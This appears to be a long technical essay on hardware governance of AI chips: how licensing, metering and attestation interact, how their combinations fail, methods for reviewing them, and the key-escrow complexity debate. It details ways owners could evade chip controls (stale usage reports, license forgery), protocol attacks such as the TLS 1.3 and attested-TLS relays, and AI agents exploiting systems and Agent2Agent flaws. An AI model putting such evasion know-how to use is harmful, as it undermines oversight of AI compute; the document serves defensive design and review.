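Owners could avoid most emergencies by renewing early and keeping one license in reserve. That reserve is a small stockpile, which the regulator wants to prevent, but it would let a chip run for only another 6.8 days if licensing stopped. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies a similar principle to a proposed system for governing AI agents with signed licenses, meters and attestation. Renewal there is slow and requires contact with the authority, but nothing the agent does between renewals may depend on reaching it.

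A regulator could also choose not to stop unlicensed chips completely. The work on hardware-enabled mechanisms that mentions Intel On Demand treats throttling as a core part of licensing, so a chip could slow down when its license runs out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that licensing could let a verifier see how chips are used without letting it veto that use. Either option reduces the harm from a missed renewal, but the regulator gives up some or all of its power to stop a chip.

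### Using license 9 before license 7

Because license IDs must rise, the chip can reject every old license by storing only one number. But suppose an owner has licenses 7, 8 and 9, and the chip uses 9 first. It will then reject the unused licenses 7 and 8, and the owner loses 2 × 10^15 cycles, or 13.6 days of computing. Petrie's procedure has the chip look for a valid license but does not specify which to choose if there are several.

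The mistake also affects the other mechanisms. If the chip stores the highest ID as a number of blown fuses, going from 6 to 9 blows three fuses instead of one. The attestation report gives 9 as the highest license used, so a regulator who estimates the chip's total use from that number will count two licenses the chip never used.

Choosing the lowest valid ID solves the problem if all three licenses are already in the chip's memory, but not if license 9 arrives before the others. A stricter rule would accept only the next number in the sequence. If license 7 goes missing, the regulator can send the same file again, because the chip will accept it only once.

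A different kind of license would avoid the problem altogether. Instead of adding cycles to a balance, it would set a limit on the chip's lifetime total:

```
license 7:  run until the lifetime count reaches 7 × 10^15
license 9:  run until the lifetime count reaches 9 × 10^15
```

Loading license 9 first would not forfeit any cycles, because its limit includes those that 7 and 8 would have allowed. Reloading an old license would not raise the limit. The chip would not need to record used licenses, so all the spare fuses could be used for the ratchet. It would need a permanent count that nobody can turn back, but saving the balance across restarts requires similar memory anyway. Intel's meter already included a counter of the processor's total powered-up time that only increased.

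### Accurate reports that do not belong together

Before renewing a license, the regulator wants to know whether the chip runs approved firmware and how much of its allowance it has used. Petrie lists the ratchet's value and license use under one attestation feature but does not define the report's format. Since NVIDIA's existing report covers firmware and settings, an engineering team might leave it unchanged and add a separate signed report for usage. The regulator could then draw a false conclusion from the two reports even if each is accurate.

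Suppose an owner has two chips, one with approved firmware and one with an old version. The owner sends the firmware report from the first and the usage report from the second. The regulator can prevent this by checking that both reports contain the same device ID, but the reports may still come from different times. An owner could combine today's firmware report with last month's usage report to hide a month of computing.

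In a more serious version, the chip once ran flawed firmware that let the owner lower the count. The owner uses the flawed firmware to sign a low reading, then installs the approved version and requests a fresh firmware report. The reading and the report both have valid signatures from the same chip, but the regulator has checked a different firmware version from the one that produced the reading.

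The repair is to put everything the regulator relies on into a single report with one signature, for example:

```
purpose:          license-renewal-v1
device ID:        the chip that made the report
nonce:            the value the regulator just sent
firmware:         current version and ratchet value
licenses:         highest ID used, number in store
meter:            cycles left, total count
last update:      total count when this firmware was installed
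spare fuses:      number left
```

The purpose label provides domain separation from the chip's other signed messages. The chip must also read all the values at the same moment, or it could use up a license between reading the license record and reading the meter. The report includes the "last update" line because a current total can include cycles that older firmware counted. If the regulator no longer trusts the older version, it can treat that part of the total as unreliable.

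Intel On Demand offers a partial model. In a Linux patch, Box (2024) describes signed measurements that cover both the license record and the meter record. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes nested attestation for a computer with several devices. Software in the virtual machine places the GPU's report inside the CPU's report, which the CPU then signs, and the machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. Nesting works only if someone checks the inner report's nonce, because a fresh outer report can contain an old inner one.

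### Sorting the failures

The table separates availability failures, which stop legitimate use, from security failures, which allow forbidden use or mislead the regulator. "One layer" means a reviewer could find the problem by reading only one mechanism's specification.

| Interaction | Failure as specified | Security risk from a careless repair | Visible from one layer? | In the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
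| Restart loses allowance | Availability | Owner restores an old balance | Yes | Remains |
| Licenses and ratchet share fuses | Both | Chip accepts licenses it cannot record | The shortage, but not the conflict | Gone, except in one variant |
| Frequency changes look like tampering | Availability | Wide tolerance hides real use | No | Replaced by possible false alarms from glitch detectors |
| Renewal needs a report | Availability | Unlicensed mode allows useful work | No | Gone unless the regulator also requires attestation |
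| License 9 cancels 7 and 8 | Availability | Chip accepts lower IDs without remembering which it has used | Yes | Gone |
| Separate firmware and usage reports | Security | Fresh report contains an old one | No | Open, because the blocks do not report use |

Two of these problems are not composition failures in the strict sense. The license order problem comes entirely from the licensing rule, and the loss at a restart is a drawback that Petrie openly accepted. Petrie also recognised that fuses might be scarce and that an owner could replay saved state. The other problems become visible only when two specifications are compared, and one of those may cover a mechanism, such as power management, that nobody thinks of as a security feature.

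Most of the failures hurt honest owners first, but they also weaken security. An owner who keeps losing paid allowance will ask for spare licenses, and each spare license lets a chip run longer after the regulator decides to stop it.

### New interactions in the 2025 design

The fresh nonces in Petrie's later design remove the problem of license order, but a restart still erases every security block's allowance. It also invalidates any license in transit to the chip, because that license won't match the new nonces.

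The blocks count operations instead of clock cycles, so they don't need to compare clocks. But Petrie suggests adding detectors for glitch attacks, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage to make a circuit skip a check. On detecting one, they reset the block's allowance. Power management also changes the voltage, so the detectors must distinguish those changes from attacks. If each of 10,000 blocks had one false alarm a century, some block on the chip would stop every 3.7 days on average. One stopped block can spoil the whole computation, which makes the chip hard to unlock illegally but also sensitive to false alarms.

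The blocks could also lock the chip permanently. If they control every path for computation and data, as Petrie recommends, the nonces cannot leave the chip after a restart, because no block has any allowance. The designer has to leave one path open for nonces and licenses and make it too limited for any other use.

Even that path could leak the owner's secrets. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and acknowledges that this may worry operators of data centres with no outside network connection. A thousand 16-byte nonces come to 16 kilobytes, and 10,000 would come to 160 kilobytes. Since proper nonces look random, an operator could not tell them from encrypted data sent by a compromised chip. Nonces built from a block ID and a counter are easier to check because the operator can predict every value.

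That version brings back the shortage of permanent memory. Daily licenses for five years use 1,825 of each block's roughly 2,000 one-time bits, leaving enough for only 35 extra restarts a year. Writing a bit also depends on a high-voltage supply outside the block, which Petrie notes an attacker might disable. If the write failed and the block added the allowance anyway, its next nonce would be the same and the old license would work again. The block should therefore read the bit back to confirm the write before it adds the allowance.

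Another variant avoids cryptography in case somebody finds a way to break it. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. A nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license must contain those bits. The owner can read every license, so each one reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits for a new license, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second.

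This estimate assumes the chip rarely restarts. If it restarted every week, the block would need 260 licenses in five years. Because the selections overlap, about 27% of the secret would still be unknown on average, or about 14 of the 50 bits in a new request. Trying all 2^14 combinations would take under five hours. A fault that causes frequent restarts only inconveniences the owner in the 2024 design, but here it would let the owner forge licenses. The authority could refuse to issue more than 100 licenses per block, but then an honest owner with an unreliable power supply would eventually lose the use of the chip.

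## Review methods and design rules for combined mechanisms

Reading specifications side by side was enough to find the conflicts in Petrie's chip design, but in a larger system a reader could easily overlook one. Several methods make the search more systematic. Some require an exact model of the system, others only a list of its settings or commands, and each misses certain kinds of failure.

### Matching assumptions with guarantees

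Assume-guarantee reasoning starts with a table of what each mechanism assumes and what it guarantees. The reviewer then checks that some part of the system guarantees every assumption. A simplified table for Petrie's 2024 design, with attestation added, has three rows:

| Mechanism | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The meter never undercounts; the chip permanently records each license it uses | The chip does no more work than the regulator has allowed |
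| Metering | The chip runs genuine firmware; all relevant work passes the counter | The count is never lower than the chip's real use |
| Attestation | The device key is secret; the chip measures its firmware honestly | The report correctly describes the chip's firmware |

Licensing needs a meter that never undercounts, which metering guarantees. The meter in turn needs genuine firmware. Secure boot and the rollback ratchet stop the chip from running anything else, so each needs its own row. Attestation does not meet this need, because it only reports to a remote party what the chip is running. Nothing guarantees that the chip can record every license, because its fuses may run out. The ratchet's row would also show a need for blank fuses, which would lead the reviewer to the conflict between licensing and the ratchet.

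Besides finding a guarantee for every assumption, the reviewer must look for assumptions that another mechanism breaks in normal operation, as in WPA2, and for properties that no guarantee covers, as in the sealed-bid auction.

Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose that two machines must each send only valid messages as long as the other does. If both send invalid messages, neither has broken its rule, so the rules don't guarantee valid messages. The circular reasoning works if each machine must send a valid message whenever every message it has received so far was valid, because then neither can be the first to send an invalid one.

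This argument works only for promises that something bad will never happen, so it cannot show that something good will eventually happen. For example, a chip locked out of license renewal, as in the worked review, could wait forever without breaking any promise.

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs no special tools, but it can check only assumptions that somebody has written down. Before Hertzbleed, few programmers would have thought to write down the assumption that the length of a clock cycle does not depend on the data being processed.

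### Searching a model for attacks

A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach and reports any sequence of steps that violates a stated property. This is easy for a chip with 48 joint states but harder for a protocol, because an attacker can open any number of sessions. Protocol provers such as Tamarin and ProVerif can prove properties for an unlimited number of sessions. They treat encryption and signatures as unbreakable and let the attacker read, block and replace every message. The user writes each step of the protocol as a rule, for example "a client that receives a nonce may sign it and send the result", and states the properties that should hold. The tool may find an attack or prove that the model allows none, but sometimes it never finishes.

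In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used Tamarin to study draft 10 of the new TLS standard. They combined the different ways of opening and resuming a connection in one model and proved that draft 10 kept session keys secret and authenticated the parties in every combination. Tamarin could not find the proofs unaided, so the researchers inspected its partial proofs and supplied intermediate results to guide the search, which took "substantial manual effort".

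They then added a feature that the standard's working group wanted. Delayed client authentication lets a server ask for the client's certificate after the handshake, much as servers had done through renegotiation. With this feature in the model, the researchers found an attack:

1. Alice connects to Eve's site, and Eve connects to the bank. Each connection produces its own key for later resumption.
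2. Alice resumes her session with Eve, and Eve resumes hers with the bank. Eve passes the nonces on unchanged but recomputes each Finished message with the key that the other side expects.
3. Eve asks the bank for a page that requires a certificate. The bank requests one, and Eve passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of her handshake with Eve. Eve forwards the signature, and the bank accepts her as Alice.

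The hash left out the Finished messages, the only part of the two resumed handshakes that differed. The attack resembles the triple handshake attack, except that Eve does not need to give both connections the same key.

Eve needed both features. In a full handshake, the hash would have included the servers' certificates, which differ. Without delayed authentication, a resumed session would have had no client signature for Eve to forward.

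Draft 11 made the client's signature cover the Finished messages too. Somebody had already proposed this change, but the working group had not known it was needed to prevent an attack. The change also required new proofs, and Cremers and colleagues were about halfway through them when they presented their work in February 2016.

A prover can miss a failure if the model leaves out the feature that causes it, as the WPA2 proofs left out key installation. These tools treat encryption as unbreakable, so they would also miss DROWN. They normally do not model message lengths, running times or mistakes in the code either.

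### Recent results on attestation protocols

Provers such as Tamarin have recently revealed several serious flaws in protocols that combine attestation with other mechanisms. Hardware components can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), whose supporters include Intel and NVIDIA, to authenticate and attest to each other. *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, studied version 1.2 of the protocol. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) later modelled all of SPDM's modes together in Tamarin and revealed an attack across modes that completely broke authentication for devices using a pre-shared key. The researchers carried out the attack on the standard's reference software, and the attack received a severity score of 9 out of 10. They then proved that a corrected version rules out all such attacks within the model. Both the reference software and the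 newest version of the standard include the correction.

Attested TLS combines attestation with a TLS handshake so that a client can check what software a server is running before sending it data. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura examined Intel's version and a draft internet standard in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026). Both sent attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The evidence described the server's configuration but did not show whose server it was, so an attacker could divert the client to a different server. The designers had replaced TLS's goal of authenticating the server with the goals of attestation, which made server authentication an unowned property, one that no part of the combination was responsible for.

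Repairing this left another weakness. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes it in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. Cocos AI bound the evidence to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker who extracted the key could relay genuine evidence to the client and receive data meant for the attested server. The developers' complete redesign of attested TLS in version 0.7.0 did not remove the flaw. Since the attack starts with a stolen key, it is, like TEE.fail, only partly a composition failure.

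Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)*, reports a ProVerif analysis of seven ways to bind evidence that the server sends during the handshake. Four used only nonces or the server's public key, which did not tie the evidence to any of the connection's secrets. The other three added a value exported early in the handshake, which tied the evidence to the initial shared secret. A new proposal by the researchers also tied it to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, but none of the eight tied it to the keys that encrypt the client's actual data. Those keys depend on handshake messages that the server sends after the evidence, so the evidence can hardly include them.

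Sardar recommends sending the evidence after the handshake instead. That may well be right, but Sardar helped write one such proposal, and its formal analysis was still under way at the time of Sardar's 2026 talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. In the talk, Sardar also claims that the security firm Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks in an extensive review of Meta's AI system. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers another repair, which ties the evidence to the current connection's state and keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity, without changes to applications or certificates.

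Some developers have accepted the findings. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft standard's authors withdrew it in July 2026 and that the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues consider the systems of Meta and Edgeless Systems still vulnerable. Their document is an internet draft without formal standing, though a conference has accepted the main paper it is based on.

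They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, since TEE.fail has none, probably because Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as out of scope. The practical risk also depends on how easily an attacker can extract the TLS key. NVD lists physical access, side channels and attacks on speculative execution as possible ways to do this.

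The flaws a formal model can reveal also depend on how much of the system it covers. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar found that adding the initialisation phase to a model of Intel's TDX exposed violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy that a model of the attestation protocol alone could not have shown.

### Looking for unsafe commands

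Analysts can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, without a formal model. They first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and work out when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might still issue an unsafe command. This can happen even when no part has broken, for example when feedback is accurate but out of date.

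On the AI chip, the regulator is a controller, the license is a command and the attestation report is feedback. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | An honest owner gets no license because the stopped chip cannot send a report |
| Given when it should not be | The regulator issues a license after seeing an old meter reading |
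| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | License 9 reaches the chip before license 7 |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | A stolen chip runs for days on a license it already has |

The examples come from the worked review, but an analyst could have found them with only a rough sketch of the design. STPA is therefore useful early, before anyone has written specifications exact enough for a prover.

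An extension called STPA-Sec adapts the method to security. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* notes that analysts who study each component of a system separately overlook how the components affect each other. It also finds that STPA-Sec neglects concerns such as data confidentiality. This is because the method focuses on commands, and a system can leak a secret even when every command is safe. The paper therefore adds data flow to the analysis and applies the result to a system for over-the-air vehicle software updates.

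*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) tested STPA combined with threat modelling on an autonomous boat. Considering security from early on helped the analysts find more risks to both security and safety, and data-flow diagrams fitted STPA better than the other threat-modelling techniques they tried. The evidence is modest because it comes from one boat and a longer list of risks is not always better. STPA also depends on the analysts' imagination. It could lead them to ask whether a login might come from the wrong connection, but it would not show them how to synchronise two TLS sessions.

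### Testing combinations of settings

Combinatorial testing checks the real system instead of a model. The tester picks a number *t* and chooses tests so that every combination of values for any *t* settings occurs at least once. The chip's license, meter and firmware can be in 48 joint states, but 16 tests can cover all 40 pairs of values. The reduction grows with the number of settings. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values.

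Whether small values of *t* are enough depends on how many variables must interact to cause a failure. *Our Research Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that across thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all software failures involved no more than six interacting variables, with most involving only one or two and progressively fewer involving three or more. If no failure involves more than *t* variables, testing every combination of *t* variables is in a sense as good as testing everything.

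In six studies covered by an older NIST summary, the maximum number of interacting factors needed to trigger a failure ranged from four to six. NIST called these data "certainly not conclusive", and in one study the researchers had planted the errors. Testing only pairs of factors is considerably riskier than testing larger combinations. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which testing pairs would have revealed between 50% and 97% of the faults.

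These figures are less reassuring when there is an attacker. Users report the failures they run into by accident, so a failure that needs several rare conditions at once seldom appears in the data. An attacker can create those conditions on purpose, or introduce something the tester never listed, such as a new protocol that uses the same key.

Combinatorial testing can miss an attack even when it depends on only a few settings. The triple handshake attack needed three, resumption, renegotiation and client certificates, which is well below NIST's limit of six. But a tester who switched on all three and connected an honest client would have seen a normal connection, because the failure appears only if somebody in the middle relays the right messages in the right order. The tester must also be able to recognise the failure, which is difficult when a Wi-Fi client that reuses a packet number still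 delivers its data. Combinatorial testing is better suited to visible failures, such as a chip that refuses a valid license after a particular combination of events.

### Analysis with AI

AI agents can already exploit some failures that involve several components. In *ProtoArena*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 80 test systems, each with several programs that communicate with each other. In one type of attack, a front-end web server and the server behind it disagree about where a request ends, so an attacker can hide one request inside another. The agents could not see the source code of the systems they attacked, and a run counted as successful only if traffic and logs showed the required effect.

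Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on 39 of 80 systems (48.8%) when the researchers explained the attack and gave it step-by-step guidance. It succeeded on 10 (12.5%) when they told it only which effect to achieve and which parts of the system it could reach. Such an agent could therefore be much more useful to a human reviewer who already suspects a particular conflict than to a reviewer who simply asks it to look for problems. Most of the attacks came from published research, so these results do not measure how often agents discover new composition failures. An agent's failure to find a problem also does not prove that a system is safe.

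In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) searched for new flaws in the specification of Agent2Agent, a standard that lets AI agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. They found 11 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit while following the specification, without relying on a coding error. In one, an agent's identity gets lost as a task passes through several other agents, which lets an attacker collect login credentials.

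In a comparison with manual expert review, 73.3% of the method's findings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct findings with the share of real flaws found, was 84.6%. These figures are consistent with 15 reported flaws, 11 of them real, and no missed expert findings. A language model given the same specification without worked examples produced no confirmed findings. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that formal grounding is essential. One such baseline is not enough to establish this for language models in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's unaided reading of a specification.

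### Six design rules

A designer can also make composition failures less likely before review begins. Six rules would have prevented many of the failures described so far, though each has a drawback.

Designers should bind each proof to its full context, including the session, the device and the software that produced it. The pizza shop charged Alice because nothing tied her handshake to the one before it. A regulator could likewise accept a false meter reading if nothing tied the reading to the firmware that produced it. Both sides have to support the binding, and the receiver has to know which values to expect. A binding to a TLS connection breaks when an organisation's own proxy decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, because the proxy looks just like a man in the middle.

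Keys and signed messages should each have one purpose. A separate key for SSLv2 would have protected TLS connections from DROWN, and purpose labels would have stopped Eve from using Alice's order confirmation as a login. Extra keys take work to manage, and labels are easy to add only during the initial design.

Every stored variable needs one owner, the only component that may change it. In WPA2, the cipher could have owned the packet number and reset it only for a new key. On the AI chip, a single component could divide the fuses between licenses and firmware versions. Other components must then send their requests to the owner, which adds delay and another interface to check. If the owner fails, everything that depends on the variable fails too.

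Designers should specify what the system does in every joint state, including those they consider unlikely. Otherwise a chip with an empty meter and outdated firmware might be unable to install the update it needs to get a license. This takes a lot of work, and adding one more mechanism with four states would turn 48 joint states into 192. A default such as "stop computing unless a rule allows it" makes the task manageable. But it will mostly apply in situations nobody thought about, so it may lock out honest owners.

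Somebody has to review the whole system again after any change. Draft 10 of TLS 1.3 had a proof of security, but adding a single feature allowed an attacker to impersonate another party. Adding the latelaunch instruction similarly undermined the security of the standard boot protocol. Repeated reviews are expensive and can delay an urgent security fix. When a review would cause such a delay, it may be reasonable to release the fix first and complete the review afterwards. An up-to-date table of assumptions reduces the work by showing reviewers which guarantees a change affects. Researchers can also extend an existing formal model instead of building a new one.

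The last rule is to leave out mechanisms that the system does not need. Sites stopped CRIME by switching off TLS compression. Sardar likewise argues against sending attestation evidence both during and after the handshake, because sending it during the handshake may add complexity without adding security. However, users lose whatever the removed mechanism did for them, and they may still need it. For example, delayed authentication replaced the renegotiation that TLS 1.3 had dropped, and its first form brought back much the same attack.

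## Does adding governance mechanisms make a chip less secure?

Opponents of on-chip governance often argue that any new mechanism gives attackers something new to exploit. Spelled out, this complexity argument has four premises:

1. Added mechanisms share keys, state or authority with those already on the chip.
2. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of mechanisms.
3. Reviewers who examine one mechanism at a time do not see these interactions.
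4. One failure would affect many chips at once, because they have the same design and trust the same keys.

If all four are true, each new mechanism makes a hidden composition failure more likely, and the failure would do serious damage. But a chip can become less secure for one party but not another. Its owner wants it to keep data confidential and keep running, while a regulator wants it to run only with permission. A flaw that unlocks stolen chips harms the regulator without exposing anyone's data, and a false alarm that halts a training run mainly harms the owner.

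### The dispute over government access to encryption

The argument dates back to a dispute over the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls and other messages with a temporary session key, and it sent an encrypted copy of that key with each message. Two federal agencies each held half of the key that decrypted the copy. Investigators who had intercepted a call could ask the agencies for the two halves. Cryptographers call such systems key escrow or key recovery.

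A receiving chip would not decrypt a message until it had received a valid escrow field, the block of data that contained the copy of the session key. But *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the chip could not verify that the copy was genuine, because doing so required the sending chip's secret key. It relied instead on a short checksum to tie the field to the session, so a sender could find by trial and error a field that passed the check but was useless to investigators. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the system, had supplied the test hardware and agreed that the results could be published.

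Critics of on-chip governance cite Clipper as a warning. This flaw let users escape the government's access, but it did not help outsiders listen to calls. The weakness was in the escrow mechanism itself, so it was not a composition failure. It is better evidence that even very capable designers can fail to make a control enforceable.

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) made the general case against such systems. Key recovery required extremely sensitive secret keys to be available around the clock, because US rules at the time called for a response within two hours. It also adds new organisations, keys and procedures that all have to work together, and it can be far more complex than the encryption it accompanies. Most of the proposals made by then, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses after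 they were first implemented.

Many of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when officials in the United States and Britain again asked for access to encrypted data. They summarized the complexity argument: "every new feature can interact with others to create vulnerabilities." By then they could also point to real failures. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government through a lawful-access function in a Vodafone switch. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one.

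The Greek case shows how much damage a misused access function can do. The NSA's result is harder to interpret without a comparison with switches that had no such function. DROWN, published the following year, supports the report's warning about old restrictions because it depended on deliberately weakened export ciphers.

### Testing the premises on AI chips

Sharing is deliberate in some designs. Petrie's 2024 design relies on older security features because this could let existing chips support licensing within a year. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a single security module that would check both the firmware and the operating license and block the chip if either was out of date.

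But a designer can make the security blocks share much less with the rest of the chip. In Petrie's 2025 design, each security block treats everything outside it as untrusted, so a bug in the chip's firmware should not change its allowance. This isolation requires new circuits, so it cannot protect chips already in use. It is also incomplete, because the blocks still share a power supply with the rest of the chip, and Hertzbleed showed that power alone can carry information from one part of a processor to another.

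The claim about growing interactions is correct as arithmetic. A chip with *n* mechanisms has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three mechanisms to ten raises the number of pairs from 3 to 45. The number of groups of two or more rises from 4 to 1,013. Suppose that each pair independently has a 2% chance of a serious conflict. The chance of at least one conflict between pairs then rises from about 6% to 60%:

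```
3 pairs:    1 − 0.98^3  =  5.9%
45 pairs:   1 − 0.98^45 = 59.7%
```

Nobody has measured the 2%, and most pairs may have no way to interact. If nine of the ten mechanisms share state only with a central module and not with each other, only nine pairs matter, and the chance falls to about 17%. The central module then needs an especially careful review, since every other mechanism depends on it. The risk of adding a mechanism therefore depends on how many connections it creates, which can't be determined from the number of mechanisms alone.

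There is good evidence that separate reviews miss interactions between mechanisms. In the worked review of Petrie's 2024 design, someone reading only one specification could not have fully understood four of the six problems. Comparing the specifications was enough to find those four, so a regulator could address much of this problem by requiring a joint review.

Abelson and colleagues were also pessimistic in 2015 because investigators would mostly use their access in secret, which makes testing harder. This concern applies less to chips, because a license check would run openly on every chip and owners would quickly report a fault that stopped legitimate work. They would have less reason to report a fault that let them work without a license. CNAS recommends official attack exercises and rewards for people who find such flaws.

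The premise about many chips failing together is the hardest to answer. If a million chips accept licenses signed with one key, a thief who copies that key can unlock all of them. With a separate key for each of 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only 50,000 chips, but separate keys help only if the thief cannot steal all 20 from the same vault. An attacker could also try to destroy the keys. Petrie warns that losing every copy would permanently disable the chips, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes the keys harder to destroy but gives a thief another target.

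The manufacturer's firmware key already creates part of this risk. Licensing adds another valuable key, which its holder must keep using for as long as the chips need licenses.

### Where the comparison with key escrow holds

A licensing authority could face the conflict that the 1997 report described between keeping a key safe and keeping it available. For the million chips in Petrie's nonce estimate, the authority would have to sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Having several parties cooperate on each signature, as Petrie proposes, would be difficult at that rate.

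If one signature covered a list of all the nonces from a chip, the load would fall to about 23 signatures a second, but each block would need extra logic to find its own nonce in the list. In Petrie's 2024 design, a million chips that each need a license every 6.8 days require fewer than two signatures a second, and the authority can prepare them in advance and keep the key offline.

A closer parallel is a 2015 scenario in which a manufacturer has to unlock smartphones for the police. The manufacturer must recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies and bind each answer to the right phone. Abelson and colleagues note that this is especially hard for devices that cannot start without a valid key, and that repairing hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible. An unlicensed AI chip that has to send a report before it can compute poses much the same difficulty.

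### Where it fails

A license check does not need access to the owner's data, unlike key escrow, which exists to give a third party a way to read private messages. The 1997 report distinguishes certification authorities from key recovery agents. A certification authority never learns its customers' secret keys, so the only direct damage from the theft of its own key is forged certificates. Stealing a recovery agent's keys may expose every customer's secrets. A licensing authority is much more like a certification authority, because a thief with its key could forge licenses but could not use them to read what a chip had processed.

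Modern encrypted connections discard each session key after use, a practice called forward secrecy, so that a later theft does not expose old messages. Escrow defeats this protection by preserving a way to recover the keys, but a stolen license key does not expose old messages. Chip licensing would also involve far fewer parties. It could work with one authority or a small group, while Abelson and colleagues counted more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone that might request escrowed keys.

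These differences weaken the argument that licensing must make data less confidential, but they do not show that every implementation would be safe. An attacker who takes over code that can stop a chip may gain enough control of the chip to do other harm. One of Petrie's security goals is therefore that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work, secretly copy data or alter a computation. Attestation can also come closer to private information than licensing does. CNAS suggests that a developer might prove which dataset it used in training while a trusted execution environment keeps the data private. That proposal would need its own confidentiality review, because the verification system would read the data and a license check does not.

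The comparison with escrow is more persuasive for availability. A user who wants private messages and an investigator who wants to read them have contradictory requirements. So do an owner who wants a chip to run at all times and a regulator who wants to be able to stop it, and engineering cannot fully satisfy both.

### When one layer catches another's failure

The complexity argument is about harmful interactions, but mechanisms can also protect each other. Engineers call this defense in depth. An attacker who gets through one layer of protection still faces the next. Suppose a thief steals the manufacturer's firmware key and signs firmware that lacks the license check. Secure boot will accept the firmware, but its hash will not be on the list of expected values, so an attestation report can reveal the change. This works only if the altered firmware cannot falsify its own measurement and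 the thief cannot also sign a new list.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that an attacker must defeat three layers and that each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now add a shared cause that defeats all three 5% of the time, such as the theft of a key that they all trust, and leave their other failures unchanged:

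```
independent:     0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1      = 0.1%
shared cause:    5% + (95% × 0.1%)    = 5.1%
```

The shared cause makes joint failure about 50 times as likely. Three layers are still better than one, which would fail 14.5% of the time under the same conditions, but even a hundred layers could not bring the joint failure rate below 5%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the rate to about 2.6%, so the designer should work on that before adding a fourth layer. Layers can also look independent when one depends on the other, as the two manufacturers' signatures did in the TEE.fail attack.

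The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to defeat every layer. But in Petrie's 2024 design, an attacker who defeats either licensing or metering can keep using the chip. If each independently fails 10% of the time, at least one fails 19% of the time. Attestation could add a layer that the attacker must also defeat, if the regulator acts on bad reports. If it independently caught nine out of ten of these failures, the attacker would succeed 1.9% of the time.

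The thousands of blocks in Petrie's 2025 design protect well against tampering with individual circuits, but identical blocks share any design flaws. Petrie therefore suggests mixing designs that rely on different cryptography, or on none, so that a single discovery cannot defeat them all. This makes a shared flaw less likely, but each variant needs its own review.

Layers that fail closed also increase downtime. If each layer is available 99.9% of the time and the chip needs all of them, a year of 8,760 hours gives:

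```
one layer:       8,760 × 0.001            =  8.8 hours down
three layers:    8,760 × (1 − 0.999^3)    = 26.3 hours down
```

This assumes independent outages. If all three layers depended on one server and always failed together, the chip would lose only 8.8 hours. Shared parts can therefore reduce downtime while making a joint security failure more likely. Licenses that last for days would also prevent some of the downtime, but an immediate attestation check before each job would not.

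Licensing can improve the security of other mechanisms. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), one purpose of offline licensing is to make owners install security updates, because the chip would eventually stop working without a renewed license. This would help with owners who neglect updates or deliberately keep a flawed version, as long as a chip with an expired license can still install the update.

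### Manufacturers and their trade association

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA rejects built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely, calling them single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip as a precedent and contrasts such controls with optional software that customers knowingly run.

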